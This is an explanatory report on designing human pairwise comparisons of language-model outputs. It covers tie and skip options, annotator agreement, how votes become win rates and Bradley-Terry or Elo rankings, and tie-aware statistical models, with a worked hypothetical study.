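# Designing human preference comparisons of AI outputs: ties, expert cases, dividing the work, and hiding model names

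## What a pairwise comparison study is and what has to be decided

In a pairwise comparison study, people read two responses that different AI models gave to the same prompt and say which is better. The models are usually large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and a prompt is whatever a user might type, such as a question, a request for a summary, or a piece of faulty code. Researchers and companies count people's judgments to rank models, and developers also use the judgments to train new models. The method is much older than chatbots. The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out a theory of comparative judgment in 1927, and *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the formula now common in AI rankings to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo.

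In this report, a battle is one prompt with two responses from different models. An annotator compares the responses and casts a vote. A vote for one of the responses is a decisive vote, and a vote that neither is better is a tie. An annotator who declines to judge, for example for lack of knowledge, skips the battle, and a skip is not a tie.

### From a prompt to a win rate

Cohere's *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model for business use, describes one such study in full. Annotators wrote most of the prompts from scratch, because competing models might already have been exposed to prompts in an existing collection. After filtering for difficulty, the company kept about 800 prompts, with 350 on general tasks, 150 on reasoning and 300 on code. Two models answered each prompt. An annotator then saw the prompt with both responses, in random order so that screen position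 would not consistently favor either model. The annotator scored each response from 1 to 5, could mark common faults, and finally voted that one response was much better, that one was slightly better, or that the two were tied. On average, 65 annotators contributed to a full run.

Cohere turns these votes into a win rate against one fixed competitor, merging "much better" with "slightly better" and splitting the ties evenly:

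win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

If each tie counts as half a win, a model with 45 wins, 20 ties and 35 losses has a win rate of (45 + 10) / 100, or 55%. A rate of 50% means that neither model is ahead. Other studies leave out ties and report the share of decisive votes, which here would be 45 of 80, or 56%, so "half-vote score" is a more exact name for the first version. Readers can't easily interpret a published win rate unless they know which version it is.

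A win rate also depends on the prompts as well as the two models. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, Command A had a win rate of 50.4% on the general prompts, 51.4% on reasoning and 46.8% on code. Weighted by the number of prompts, that comes to about 49%, slightly behind GPT-4o. Without the code prompts it would be just under 51%, slightly ahead. Gaps this small may be noise, but the choice of prompts can affect which model wins.

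### From win rates to a ranking

With two models the win rate is the whole result. With thirty, many pairs will have met seldom or never, and the usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every model a single positive number, its strength. If models A and B have strengths a and b, the chance that A beats B is

a / (a + b)

If A wins 60 of 100 decisive votes against B, their strengths could be 3 and 2, since 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.6. They could also be 30 and 20, because only the ratio matters. If B beats a third model, C, in two-thirds of decisive votes and B's strength is 2, then C's strength is 1. The formula then predicts that A would beat C in 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%, of decisive votes, even though A and C were never compared directly. This works only if a chain of comparisons links all the models.

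Leaderboards usually convert these strengths to the Elo scale, which comes from chess. On this scale, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one. If A's odds of beating B are three to two, A leads by roughly 70 points. Some systems skip the joint calculation and adjust the ratings after each vote. NVIDIA's annotation tool, for example, starts every model at 1500 and updates both models' ratings after each comparison with a method called Glicko-2.

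The model cannot represent circular preferences, which Fang and colleagues illustrate with rock, paper, scissors. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of strengths can reproduce their votes, and the ranking will show an order that does not exist. This can happen even when everyone votes carefully, for instance when one AI model wins on accuracy, another on tone and a third on brevity. The basic formula also has no place for ties, but statisticians have extended it to include them.

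### Evaluating models and training them

The same formula applies to both uses of preference votes, with strengths assigned to models in evaluation and to individual responses in training. For training, a developer builds a second system, the reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score. The developer adjusts the reward model until the difference between two responses' scores predicts which one people chose. The reward model can then score responses that no human has seen, and the developer trains the language model to write responses that score well. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

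An evaluation needs the same few models in every battle and prompts that resemble the intended use, while training data needs variety. Errors in training data also have wider effects. If annotators favor long answers, an evaluation will misjudge one pair of models, but a reward model will learn to favor length, and so will the models trained with it. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks from language-technology papers published from 2018 to 2025. It found that papers that used annotators to evaluate models left out details of recruitment, pay, training and quality control more often than papers that built datasets. These omissions are a problem because an evaluation is often the main evidence for a paper's central claim.

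### Why compare two responses instead of scoring one

To score a response, an annotator has to judge it against a standard they keep in mind. Standards differ between people (one annotator's 3 is another's 4), and they change over time. The best evidence of change over time comes from Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, who studied 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public website for blind comparisons. They kept only comparisons between models whose versions never changed. Voters could prefer one response, call a tie or say that both were bad, which requires judging the responses against a standard.

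For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%. In the fourteen pairs that met often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, but the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. Harder prompts do not seem to explain the rise in "both bad" votes, which remained after controlling for the prompts' language, content and difficulty, and also appeared within the same person's votes over time. Absolute verdicts alone would have hidden the models' improvement. Across the whole site, the "both bad" share was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although a typical model from the end of the period would have an expected win rate of 78% against a typical one from the start.

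Annotators also tend to agree more when they compare items than when they rate them, though how much more varies. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts rate and compare the same 150 Chinese paintings. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, where 0 means no agreement between rankings and 1 means identical rankings. The comparisons scored 0.795 and the ratings 0.697. The experts had made twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalized the numbers. This result for paintings may not hold for chatbot answers.

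*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller gain in machine translation, which is closer to the subject of this report. Professional translators either marked the errors in one translation at a time or chose the better of two. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, choosing raised agreement from 0.22 to 0.24 for Chinese into English and from 0.23 to 0.24 for English into German. The researchers estimated that choosing cost about a third less, but part of that saving must come from dropping the error marking. The tendency of raters' standards to drift is a stronger reason to use comparisons than the gain in agreement.

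A pairwise comparison doesn't show whether the winning answer is any good. A model may win 70% of its comparisons with answers nobody should act on, if its opponent is worse. Zhao and colleagues anchored their comparisons to a scale by using ratings that the experts agreed on, and Cohere's scores from 1 to 5 can serve the same purpose. A "both bad" button is a simpler way to record that neither answer is good enough.

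### Hired annotators and public arenas

Cohere's study used an assigned pool, in which the organizer hires the annotators, picks the prompts and decides who judges what. In a public arena, visitors do most of this themselves. Arena, as Chatbot Arena is now called, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* describes how a visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models, votes, and then learns which models they were. Anyone may take part, and according to Arena's *FAQ* only votes cast while the names are hidden count toward the ranking. Voters are unpaid and don't have to vote when unsure. The results still matter commercially. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached annualized revenue of 100 million dollars.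 Governments also run arenas. *compar:IA* (2026) presents a French one that has released more than 600,000 prompts and over 250,000 votes.

A major advantage of an arena is that the voter wrote the prompt and knows what a useful answer would be. But Cohere points out that visitors' prompts often lean toward simpler topics and that a new model may need several thousand votes before its rating is reliable. Only one visitor votes on each battle, so agreement between annotators also cannot be measured. An organizer with an assigned pool of annotators can measure it by giving the same battle to two people.

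The organizer also has to decide who will vote. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, criticize arenas for relying on self-selected voters. They work for Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants, so they have an interest in this criticism, but their data support it. They paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, recruited by age, ethnicity and politics, to talk with two unnamed models at once about topics the participants chose. Age mattered most. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, in a field of 28. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans under 35 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. A ranking is therefore incomplete without a description of its voters, however the organizer found them.

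### Measuring agreement

Where two annotators have judged the same battles, the simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of battles on which they gave the same vote. It flatters them, because two people who vote at random will also agree now and then. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Take two annotators who have judged the same 100 battles:

| First annotator | Second: A better | Second: tie | Second: B better | Total |
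|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better | 40 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Tie | 5 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| B better | 5 | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 20 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 10 + 20 = 70 battles, so raw agreement is 0.70. If each had kept the same totals but voted without looking, both would have chosen A in 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the battles, a tie in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and B in 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which makes 0.38. Kappa is the part of the remaining distance that they actually covered:

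kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and negative values are possible.

Correcting for chance lowers the agreement score most when one answer dominates. If both annotators choose A in 90 battles and B in 10, and they agree on 82 of the As and 2 of the Bs, raw agreement rises to 0.84. But chance alone would give 0.82, so kappa falls to 0.11. Kunilovskaya and colleagues encountered the extreme case when they checked whether papers stated their annotators' political orientation. None in their sample did, so the coders agreed perfectly, but their agreement didn't show whether they would have recognized such a statement.

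Cohere reports 77.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.55 between a panel of AI judges and humans who compared the safety of responses. These figures imply that the panel and the humans would agree about half the time by chance. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares an AI judge with native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese, and finds kappas between 0.63 and 0.66. When neither the judge nor the humans called a tie, they picked the same winner 88 to 93% of the time. Much of their disagreement was therefore about whether to call a tie.

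Clear instructions seem to help annotators agree. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators who followed a detailed protocol for comparing pairs reached kappas of 0.67 to 0.77 and were unanimous on 70 of 100 items.

### Four decisions and an invented study

Before voting starts, the organizer has to decide which options to give annotators, because those who see no difference and can't declare a tie will guess, and their guesses will count as preferences. The organizer also has to decide who judges questions that need specialist knowledge, since a reader who can't check an answer can be persuaded by one that is fluent but wrong. The comparisons must be divided so that the preferences of a few very active annotators aren't mistaken for those of the whole group. Finally, hiding which model wrote each response keeps annotators from voting based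 on a model's reputation.

In a hypothetical study, a team has to choose between two models, A and B, for an assistant that will answer everyday questions and some medical ones. It has collected one response from each model to 500 general prompts and 100 medical prompts, and each pair of responses forms a battle. The team has 10 general annotators and 3 physicians available. It still has to decide what the voting buttons will say, who will see the medical battles, how many people will judge each battle, and how to remove clues to which model wrote each response.

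## Which answers annotators may give, and when to allow a tie

Suppose that in the hypothetical study one general annotator judges each of the 500 general battles and may call a tie. Model A wins 210 battles, model B wins 170, and 120 end in ties, so A's half-vote score is (210 + 60) / 500, or 54%. If ties were not allowed and annotators settled those 120 battles at random, A would still score 54% on average, though chance could move the result by about two points either way. But annotators who see no difference in quality may choose based on something else, such as length. If B's answers were usually longer, B might win 80 of the 120 battles and A 40, which would leave both models with 250 wins.

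### Forced choice

In a forced choice, annotators must pick one of the two responses. Every comparison then has a winner, which suits the basic Bradley–Terry formula, but nobody can later tell confident votes from guesses.

One argument for this design is that people often have a slight preference that they won't report if they can call a tie instead. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found such hidden preferences in an AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-5. On 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 gave both responses the same score although one was better by the study's reference standard. When asked to compare the two directly, it named a winner 97.9% of the time, with 78.5% accuracy. But GPT-5 could still call a tie in these comparisons, so the result is better evidence for asking people to compare responses directly than for removing the tie option.

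Annotators can also use a tie button to avoid work. Survey researchers have had a similar debate about "no opinion" options. In nine experiments reported in 2002, Jon Krosnick and colleagues found that these options appealed most to people with less education and to those who put little effort into the survey, and that leaving them out didn't make the answers worse. Having no opinion differs from judging two things equal, so the finding applies only partly to ties. But Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern among the experts who compared Chinese paintings. The experts' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who called more ties agreed less with the group's ranking.

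Forced choice works well when the organizer already knows which response is better, as in a test for new annotators. *HREF* (2024), a study of how well models follow instructions, admitted only people who judged at least 9 of 10 easy pairs correctly. Those annotators could choose a tie in the study itself.

### The same pairs with and without a tie button

The most direct experiment comes from web search. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, Hui and Berberich (2021) took 12 search queries with 12 documents each and formed all 66 possible pairs for each query, 792 in total. Paid online workers judged which document in a pair was more relevant. One version of the task required them to choose, and the other also let them call the documents equivalent. Hui and Berberich had at least three workers judge each pair in each version and combined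 the answers by weighted majority.

Workers agreed much more under forced choice. Fleiss' kappa, a form of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.50, against 0.25 with the tie button. Most of the disagreement was about when to call a tie. When the researchers merged the two decisive answers, leaving only "tie" and "not a tie", kappa fell to 0.07, which means workers hardly agreed on which pairs were equivalent.

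Forced choices also formed a consistent order more often. If people prefer X to Y and Y to Z, they should prefer X to Z. Among sets of three documents, 96% passed this kind of test under forced choice and 75% with ties allowed. Most of the failures were in sets with at least two ties, only 32% of which were consistent. Two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one, so these failures don't necessarily mean that workers were careless. An organizer shouldn't assume that X and Z are equal just because each tied with Y.

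Trained assessors had graded the documents beforehand, which gives a standard for accuracy. On the 576 pairs with different grades, the combined votes came out as follows:

| Version | Chose the better document | Called a tie | Chose the worse document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 81% | not available | 19% |
| Tie allowed | 62% | 31% | 7% |

Forced choice recovered some weak preferences. It produced about 113 more right answers than the version with ties, but also about 68 more wrong ones. If these extra answers came from the 181 pairs that workers otherwise called ties, the workers were right on about 62% of those pairs, only slightly better than guessing.

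Hui and Berberich conclude that forced choice gives better judgments, but this depends on how they treated the other 216 pairs, to which the assessors had given equal grades. A forced choice can never match a tie, and before any adjustment, forced choices agreed with the assessors less than the version with ties did (a kappa of 0.36 against 0.42). Hui and Berberich then assumed that forced choices would match the assessors' true preference on half of the 216 pairs, which raised the forced-choice kappa to 0.53.

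Allowing ties may even reduce the number of judgments needed to rank models. Suppose the better document in each of the 576 pairs had come from the same search engine. That engine's score would be 81% under forced choice and 77% if each tie counted as half a win. The second score shows a smaller lead but varies less by chance. Forced choice would need about a fifth more judgments to establish the lead with the same confidence, by a rough calculation from these figures.

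*A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) reached a similar result by simulating 10,000 experiments. The simulated observers chose "no preference" whenever the difference between two items fell below a randomly varying threshold. Splitting these answers evenly between the two items narrowed the confidence intervals but made real differences look smaller than they were. The guide calls the "no preference" option controversial, and some researchers still dispute it, including some who run taste tests.

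### Ties in training data

When a team only wants to know which of two models is better, random guesses in favor of each model largely cancel out. They do more harm in training, because the developer uses each vote as evidence about two particular responses. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives an example from a well-known forced-choice dataset, in which a user wants help setting up an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user wants. The annotator had to reject one of them, although reward models trained on the dataset give the two almost identical scores.

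Guesses also make people's preferences look weaker than they are. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer the first response, 20 prefer the second, and 20 see no difference. Among those with a preference, the first response wins by three to one. If the other 20 have to choose at random, the count becomes about 70 to 30, or 2.3 to one. Liu and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on such votes will underestimate the strength of preferences even with unlimited data. Their proof assumes that guesses split evenly between the two responses, rather than favoring longer or more confidently worded ones.

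*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured what this does to a trained model. It started from direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less so, without a separate reward model. DPO does this even when the two responses are equally good. For such pairs, the paper's alternative, also called TODO, leaves the language model unchanged if it already scores the two responses equally, and otherwise brings their scores closer together.

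With votes from Chatbot Arena, adding ties until they made up 17% of the data lowered DPO's accuracy in predicting preferences from 77.5% to 76.3% and raised TODO's from 76.8% to 78.5%. On a second dataset, where ties were pairs with equal scores from GPT-4, both methods' accuracy fell by about one percentage point when 20% of the data were ties. TODO also did better than DPO on several benchmarks when the data contained no ties, so some of its advantage doesn't come from how it handles ties. This is modest evidence that forcing ties into preferences does harm, and weaker evidence that training on ties helps. A developer who collects ties can at least choose whether to use them, whereas guesses in forced-choice data are hard to find afterward.

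### Correct ties and hidden differences

A tie is correct if the two responses would serve the user equally well. It is wrong if one response is better and the annotator missed the reason, ignored it or wrongly dismissed it as trivial. In the search experiment, about 42% of the ties were correct, judging by the assessors' grades. That figure is low partly because few of the pairs had equal grades.

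In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) show how instructions can turn real differences into ties. They built 100 pairs in which both responses reached the right answer but one left out or weakened a necessary step in the reasoning. Two people checked the pairs, and both preferred the complete response in 91 of them. In another 100 pairs, the only difference was that one response was slightly more specific. On 96 of these, at least one of the two people called a tie, so a tie was a reasonable answer.

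The researchers then gave AI judges the pairs with the missing step and increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations and other aspects of presentation. When the instructions put correctness first, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the better response 71.5% of the time and otherwise called a tie. Under the strictest wording, the three commercial judges chose the better response only 2% to 15% of the time. The same judges still picked the right response at least 93% of the time when the other was plainly wrong, so an organizer who tests instructions only on obvious errors would miss the problem.

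People may not follow instructions as literally as these AI judges did, but the experiment still gives reason for caution about a common kind of advice. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), for instance, tells annotators to evaluate content rather than presentation. That is sensible if one response just has more headings, but in a repair manual, a clear order of steps can be an advantage. Instructions should therefore specify which differences annotators should ignore.

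### How studies word the tie option

In *Aya Model*, Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) evaluated a language model that covers 101 languages and told annotators to use ties "sparingly". Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), by contrast, told annotators not to force a preference in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*. Both instructions address how readily annotators should call a tie, but neither defines one. An annotator told to use ties sparingly may not know whether to call another tie after seeing ten equivalent pairs in a row.

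*Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), a study of creative ideas, gives a usable rule for ties. Annotators may call a tie only when neither response has a stable advantage that they could explain. They may not use ties to express uncertainty when one response is clearly better on the quality in question. Under this rule, annotators need a reason for their answer, which another annotator can check. None of these studies tested different wordings on the same people, so the reason to prefer this one is its clarity.

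Without a shared definition of a tie, the number of ties depends heavily on who is judging. Liu and colleagues gave two AI models the same instructions for finding ties in a dataset of more than 160,000 pairs. Meta's Llama 3 marked 847, and Alibaba's Qwen2 marked 3,553. Human tie rates vary too. Annotators in *HREF* spent about three minutes on each pair and called 4.9% of them ties. Workers in the search experiment spent about half a minute and called 39% ties. The tasks also differed greatly, so time alone can't explain the gap.

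Published tie rates for Chatbot Arena also differ. Guo and colleagues count 29.4% ties in an early release of its data. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, rising to 21.1% for closely matched models. The 11.4% figure may leave out "both bad" votes. As the previous section noted, those votes made up 17.1% on average in a larger set of Arena data, and adding them to 11.4% gives 28.5%, close to the 29.4% in the early release. A published tie rate is hard to interpret unless the study also lists the answers annotators could choose.

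### "Both good" and "both bad"

Splitting the tie button into "both good" and "both bad" gives the team more information for almost no extra effort. If 80 of the 120 ties in the hypothetical study are "both good" and 40 are "both bad", the two models often do equally well. If 20 are "both good" and 100 are "both bad", neither model gave an acceptable answer to at least a fifth of the prompts. A's half-vote score is 54% in both cases, but in the second the team may not want to use either model.

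The "both bad" count gives only a minimum estimate of how often both responses are poor, because annotators can instead vote for the less bad one. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, told annotators to choose a partly relevant response over a garbage one. That is right for a comparison, but it leaves many failures among the votes that pick a winner. If a team needs to know how often a model fails, it should also ask annotators whether the winning response is good enough to use.

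*PARIKSHA* also shows how a tie option can collect votes that don't mean a tie. Its third option was "both are equal", but the instructions reserved it for cases where the annotator couldn't analyze the responses or where both were useless. If both were good, annotators had to pick the better one, so a vote for "equal" almost never meant that the responses were equally good. The guidelines in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* avoid this problem by offering "Tie" and "Both Fail" as separate answers.

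### Scales that record how much better a response is

A graded scale separates narrow wins from clear ones, and a scale with a midpoint also allows a tie. Cohere found that using a five-point scale with a midpoint didn't change the ranking of models but made annotators more confident in their answers. The finer scale may therefore add little to rankings, but it is more useful for training, because a developer can give clear preferences more weight.

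A scale without a midpoint makes annotators choose between the two responses but lets them say how strong their preference is. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a training dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons that NVIDIA collected with such a scale. Annotators chose one of six answers, from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) to "Response 2 is much better" (3), with no zero. They could also say that neither response was valid. Three to five people judged each pair and gave a short reason for their choice.

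NVIDIA then removed every pair that anyone had called invalid. For each remaining pair, it kept the three votes closest to one another, dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points, and rounded their average to a whole number. Votes of 1, 1 and −1 average one third, which rounds to zero, so this two-to-one split becomes a tie even though the annotators could not choose one. NVIDIA published these ties but left them out when it trained its reward models.

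*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested whether the degrees of preference in this dataset are meaningful by checking whether the strength of some annotators' preferences predicted whether another annotator would favor the same response. Over 57,566 votes, the correlation was a moderate 0.30. Part of it comes from NVIDIA's filtering, which dropped pairs whose votes differed by more than two points, so a vote of 2 can't appear beside a vote for the other response. The same filtering inflates the dataset's reported agreement, a kappa of 0.89.

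People also use scales differently. HelpSteer3 votes cluster around "better", the middle degree of preference, on general, scientific and programming prompts, but around zero on multilingual prompts. A different company supplied the multilingual annotators, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the two companies trained their annotators to be more or less emphatic, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. A "2" from one group may therefore reflect the same strength of preference as a "1" from another.

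Two older projects let annotators record near-ties. OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked several responses to a prompt at once and could give two of them the same rank. Meta's annotators for Llama 2 had to choose a response, but the weakest preference they could give was "negligibly better / unsure". A developer can see from this rating which response the annotator chose and that the choice shouldn't be relied on. But the developer can't tell whether the responses were nearly equal or the annotator was unsure.

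Another way to keep both kinds of information is to ask a second question. In *SAM Audio* (2025), a study of a model that separates sounds, annotators scored two outputs and then said which they preferred. Adding the preference question improved agreement and widened the gap between the scores by about 0.15 points per item. Annotators may have adjusted their scores to fit their stated preference. The full procedure took about two minutes per item, compared with one minute for a plain comparison. Asking "Which would you pick if you had to?" only after a tie should take much less time.

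### Skips

Annotators who can't judge a battle need a skip option that doesn't affect the score. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 battles, B wins 20, and annotators can't judge the other 20. If those 20 count as skips, A's half-vote score is 60 / 80, or 75%. If they count as ties, it falls to (60 + 10) / 100, or 70%, and A looks weaker only because annotators lacked the knowledge or information to judge.

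Some protocols mix the two. Sun and colleagues offered a single answer for "both bad / cannot judge", so nobody can tell how many of those votes were criticisms of the responses. Üstün and colleagues offered "both good", "both bad" and a separate answer for incomprehensible prompts. In *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?*, annotators could flag a missing or cut-off response but still had to vote where possible. Such a flag lets the organizer find technical faults without losing usable judgments. Skips for lack of knowledge matter most on specialist prompts, such as the 100 medical ones in the hypothetical study.

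### Reducing ties by choosing different prompts

An organizer can also reduce ties by choosing which pairs annotators see first. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) proposed starting with the pairs whose responses differ most. For each prompt, they calculated the difference between the probabilities that each model had assigned to the words of its own response, then sorted the prompts from the largest difference to the smallest. This requires access to the models' probabilities but no human judgments.

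The method worked best on closely related models. Among the first 20% of prompts, it reduced ties between two sizes of Google's Flan-T5 by about 55% compared with a random order, and between two sizes of another model, Dolly, by 22%. Between Flan-T5 and Dolly, ordering prompts by the same measure raised ties by 1.4%, while using a related measure lowered them by about 10%. These models are now old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

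Selecting prompts this way also changes what the study measures. Suppose the hypothetical team can afford only 250 of the 500 general battles and chooses those with the most dissimilar responses. A wins 130, B wins 95, and 25 are ties, which gives A a half-vote score of 57%. In the 250 unjudged battles, A would have won 80 and B 75, with 95 ties, for a score of 51%. The score for all 500 is still 54%, so the selection makes A's advantage look larger than an ordinary user would find it.

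Boubdir and colleagues acknowledge that their method under-represents prompts on which models behave alike, including those that both models handle very well or very badly. They recommend it for deciding what to judge first on a limited budget, but advise against using it to decide which prompts to exclude. It suits a team that only wants to know which of two similar versions is better, but estimating how often users would notice the difference requires a random sample of prompts, including those that produce ties.

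### Which buttons to use

Most evaluations should allow ties, since people do meet equivalent responses and a forced vote hides that fact. The purpose of the study determines the rest:

| Purpose | Answers to offer | What to do with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between models or ranking them | A, B, both good, both bad, skip | Report both kinds and count each tie as half a win |
| Comparing two very similar versions | The same, with a second question after each tie | Report the second answers separately |
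| Collecting training data | A graded scale with a midpoint, plus skip | Train on them if the method allows it, or leave them out |
| Checking whether responses are good enough | A, B, both good, both bad, skip, and whether the winner is usable | Count failures in wins as well as ties |
| Testing annotators on pairs with a known winner | A or B | None |

The hypothetical team is choosing between two models, so it offers the five answers in the first row. Its instructions define a tie by the reason an annotator could give, and they set no target for the number of ties:

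> Read the prompt and both responses to the end, then decide which response would be more useful to the person who wrote the prompt. Choose "A is better" or "B is better" if you can name a difference that would matter to that person, even a small one. If both responses are poor but one is clearly less so, choose that one. Ignore length, headings and tone unless they make a response easier or harder to use. Choose "Both good" if both responses are good enough to use and you have looked for a difference that would matter to that person but found none. Choose "Both bad" if neither is good enough to use and neither is better than the other. Call as many or as few ties as you find, but please don't call one to save time or because the decision is difficult. Choose "Skip" if you don't have the knowledge to judge, if you can't understand the prompt, or if part of a response is missing. Give the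 reason for your answer in one sentence.

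## Counting ties and deciding how many battles are needed

The hypothetical team now has one vote on each of its 500 general battles, with no skips. Model A won 210, model B won 165, and 125 were ties, counting "both good" and "both bad" together. These results replace the figures assumed in the previous section. Model A is ahead, but the size of its lead depends on how the team counts the ties.

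### Dropping, splitting or penalizing ties

The simplest method is to drop the ties. A then has 210 of 375 decisive votes, or 56%. This figure is right for finding out which model people prefer when they have a preference, but it doesn't show how often they have one. If 450 of the 500 votes had been ties and A had won the rest by 28 to 22, its share would still be 56%.

Counting each tie as half a vote for each model gives A a score of (210 + 62.5) / 500, or 54.5%. The more ties there are, the closer this score gets to 50%, so it partly reflects how often users would notice a difference. The method is common in work on Chatbot Arena. For example, *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) analyzes 1.8 million of the site's votes and scores "tie" and "both bad" as one half.

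The team could also count every tie against one of the models. If ties count against A, its score is 210 / 500, or 42%. If they count against B, A's score is 335 / 500, or 67%. Neither number is a fair estimate of which model is better, but the first can be useful if the team already runs B and is deciding whether to pay more for A. Switching would improve the answer on 42% of prompts, worsen it on 33% and make no difference on the other 25%.

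### Models with a tie parameter

The two best-known extensions of the Bradley–Terry model to ties each add one tie parameter, which the team estimates from the votes along with the models' strengths.

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published the first in 1967. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, explain its tie parameter as a threshold. The annotator perceives some difference between the responses and calls a tie if the difference is too small. With strengths a and b and a tie parameter θ (theta), the formulas are:

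chance that A wins = a / (a + θb)

chance that B wins = b / (b + θa)

chance of a tie = 1 − the other two

When θ is 1, ties never happen and the formulas reduce to Bradley–Terry. A larger θ makes ties more likely and lowers each model's chance of winning.

Roger Davidson's version, from 1970, gives ties a term of their own, with a tie parameter ν (nu) that can be zero or more:

chance that A wins = a / (a + b + ν√(ab))

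chance that B wins = b / (a + b + ν√(ab))

chance of a tie = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

With only two models, the team can solve Davidson's formulas by hand. The strength ratio is wins / losses, which is 210 / 165, or 1.27. The tie parameter is ties / √(wins × losses), which is 125 / √(210 × 165), or 0.67.

In Rao and Kupper's formulas, A won 42% of all battles, so θb/a is 0.58 / 0.42, or 1.38. B won 33%, so θa/b is 0.67 / 0.33, or 2.03. Multiplying them gives θ² = 2.80, so θ is 1.67. Dividing the second by the first gives (a/b)² = 1.47, so the strength ratio a/b is 1.21.

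A tie parameter is easier to understand as a tie rate. If two models are equally strong, Davidson's formula predicts ties in ν / (2 + ν) of their battles, and Rao and Kupper's predicts ties in (θ − 1) / (θ + 1). Both rates are 25% here. With the same tie parameters, the predictions differ when one model is much stronger. If it wins ten decisive votes for each one it loses, Davidson's formula predicts 16% ties and Rao and Kupper's predicts 12%.

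On the Elo scale, A's lead varies with the method:

| Method | Result for A | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 56% | 42 |
| Half-votes | 54.5% | 31 |
| Ties count against A | 42% | −56 |
| Davidson | strength ratio 1.27 | 42 |
| Rao–Kupper | strength ratio 1.21 | 33 |

A published lead of 42 points and another of 31 may therefore come from the same votes.

### Choosing between the methods

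Davidson's version gives the same lead as dropping the ties, because the number of ties has no effect on the strength ratio of two models. The statistician H. A. David objected to this, and Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, illustrates the objection with chess. In one match, a player wins 48 games, loses 24 and draws none. In a second match, a player wins 32, loses 8 and draws 32. Both players score 48 out of 72 if a draw counts as half a win. Davidson's formula makes the first player twice as strong as the opponent and the second player four times as strong, even though the 32 draws suggest a close match.

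Edwards recommends estimating the strengths from the half-win scores first and fitting the tie parameter afterward. For the hypothetical study, this gives a strength ratio of 272.5 / 227.5, or 1.20, the same as counting ties as half-votes.

David's objection matters less when ranking many models. If every pair has the same number of comparisons and all pairs share one tie parameter, Davidson's version ranks the models by their half-vote scores. Rao and Kupper's version doesn't always do so, and neither does dropping ties. If two AI models had the chess players' results against the same opponent, half-votes would rank them equally, but dropping ties would give one a score of 67% and the other 80%.

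Using half-votes also makes an implicit assumption about how often ties occur. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) shows that giving half a point for a draw, as Elo does, amounts to using Davidson's formula with ν fixed at 2. Equal opponents would then draw half their games, twice the rate in the hypothetical study, so a team that wants to predict ties should estimate ν.

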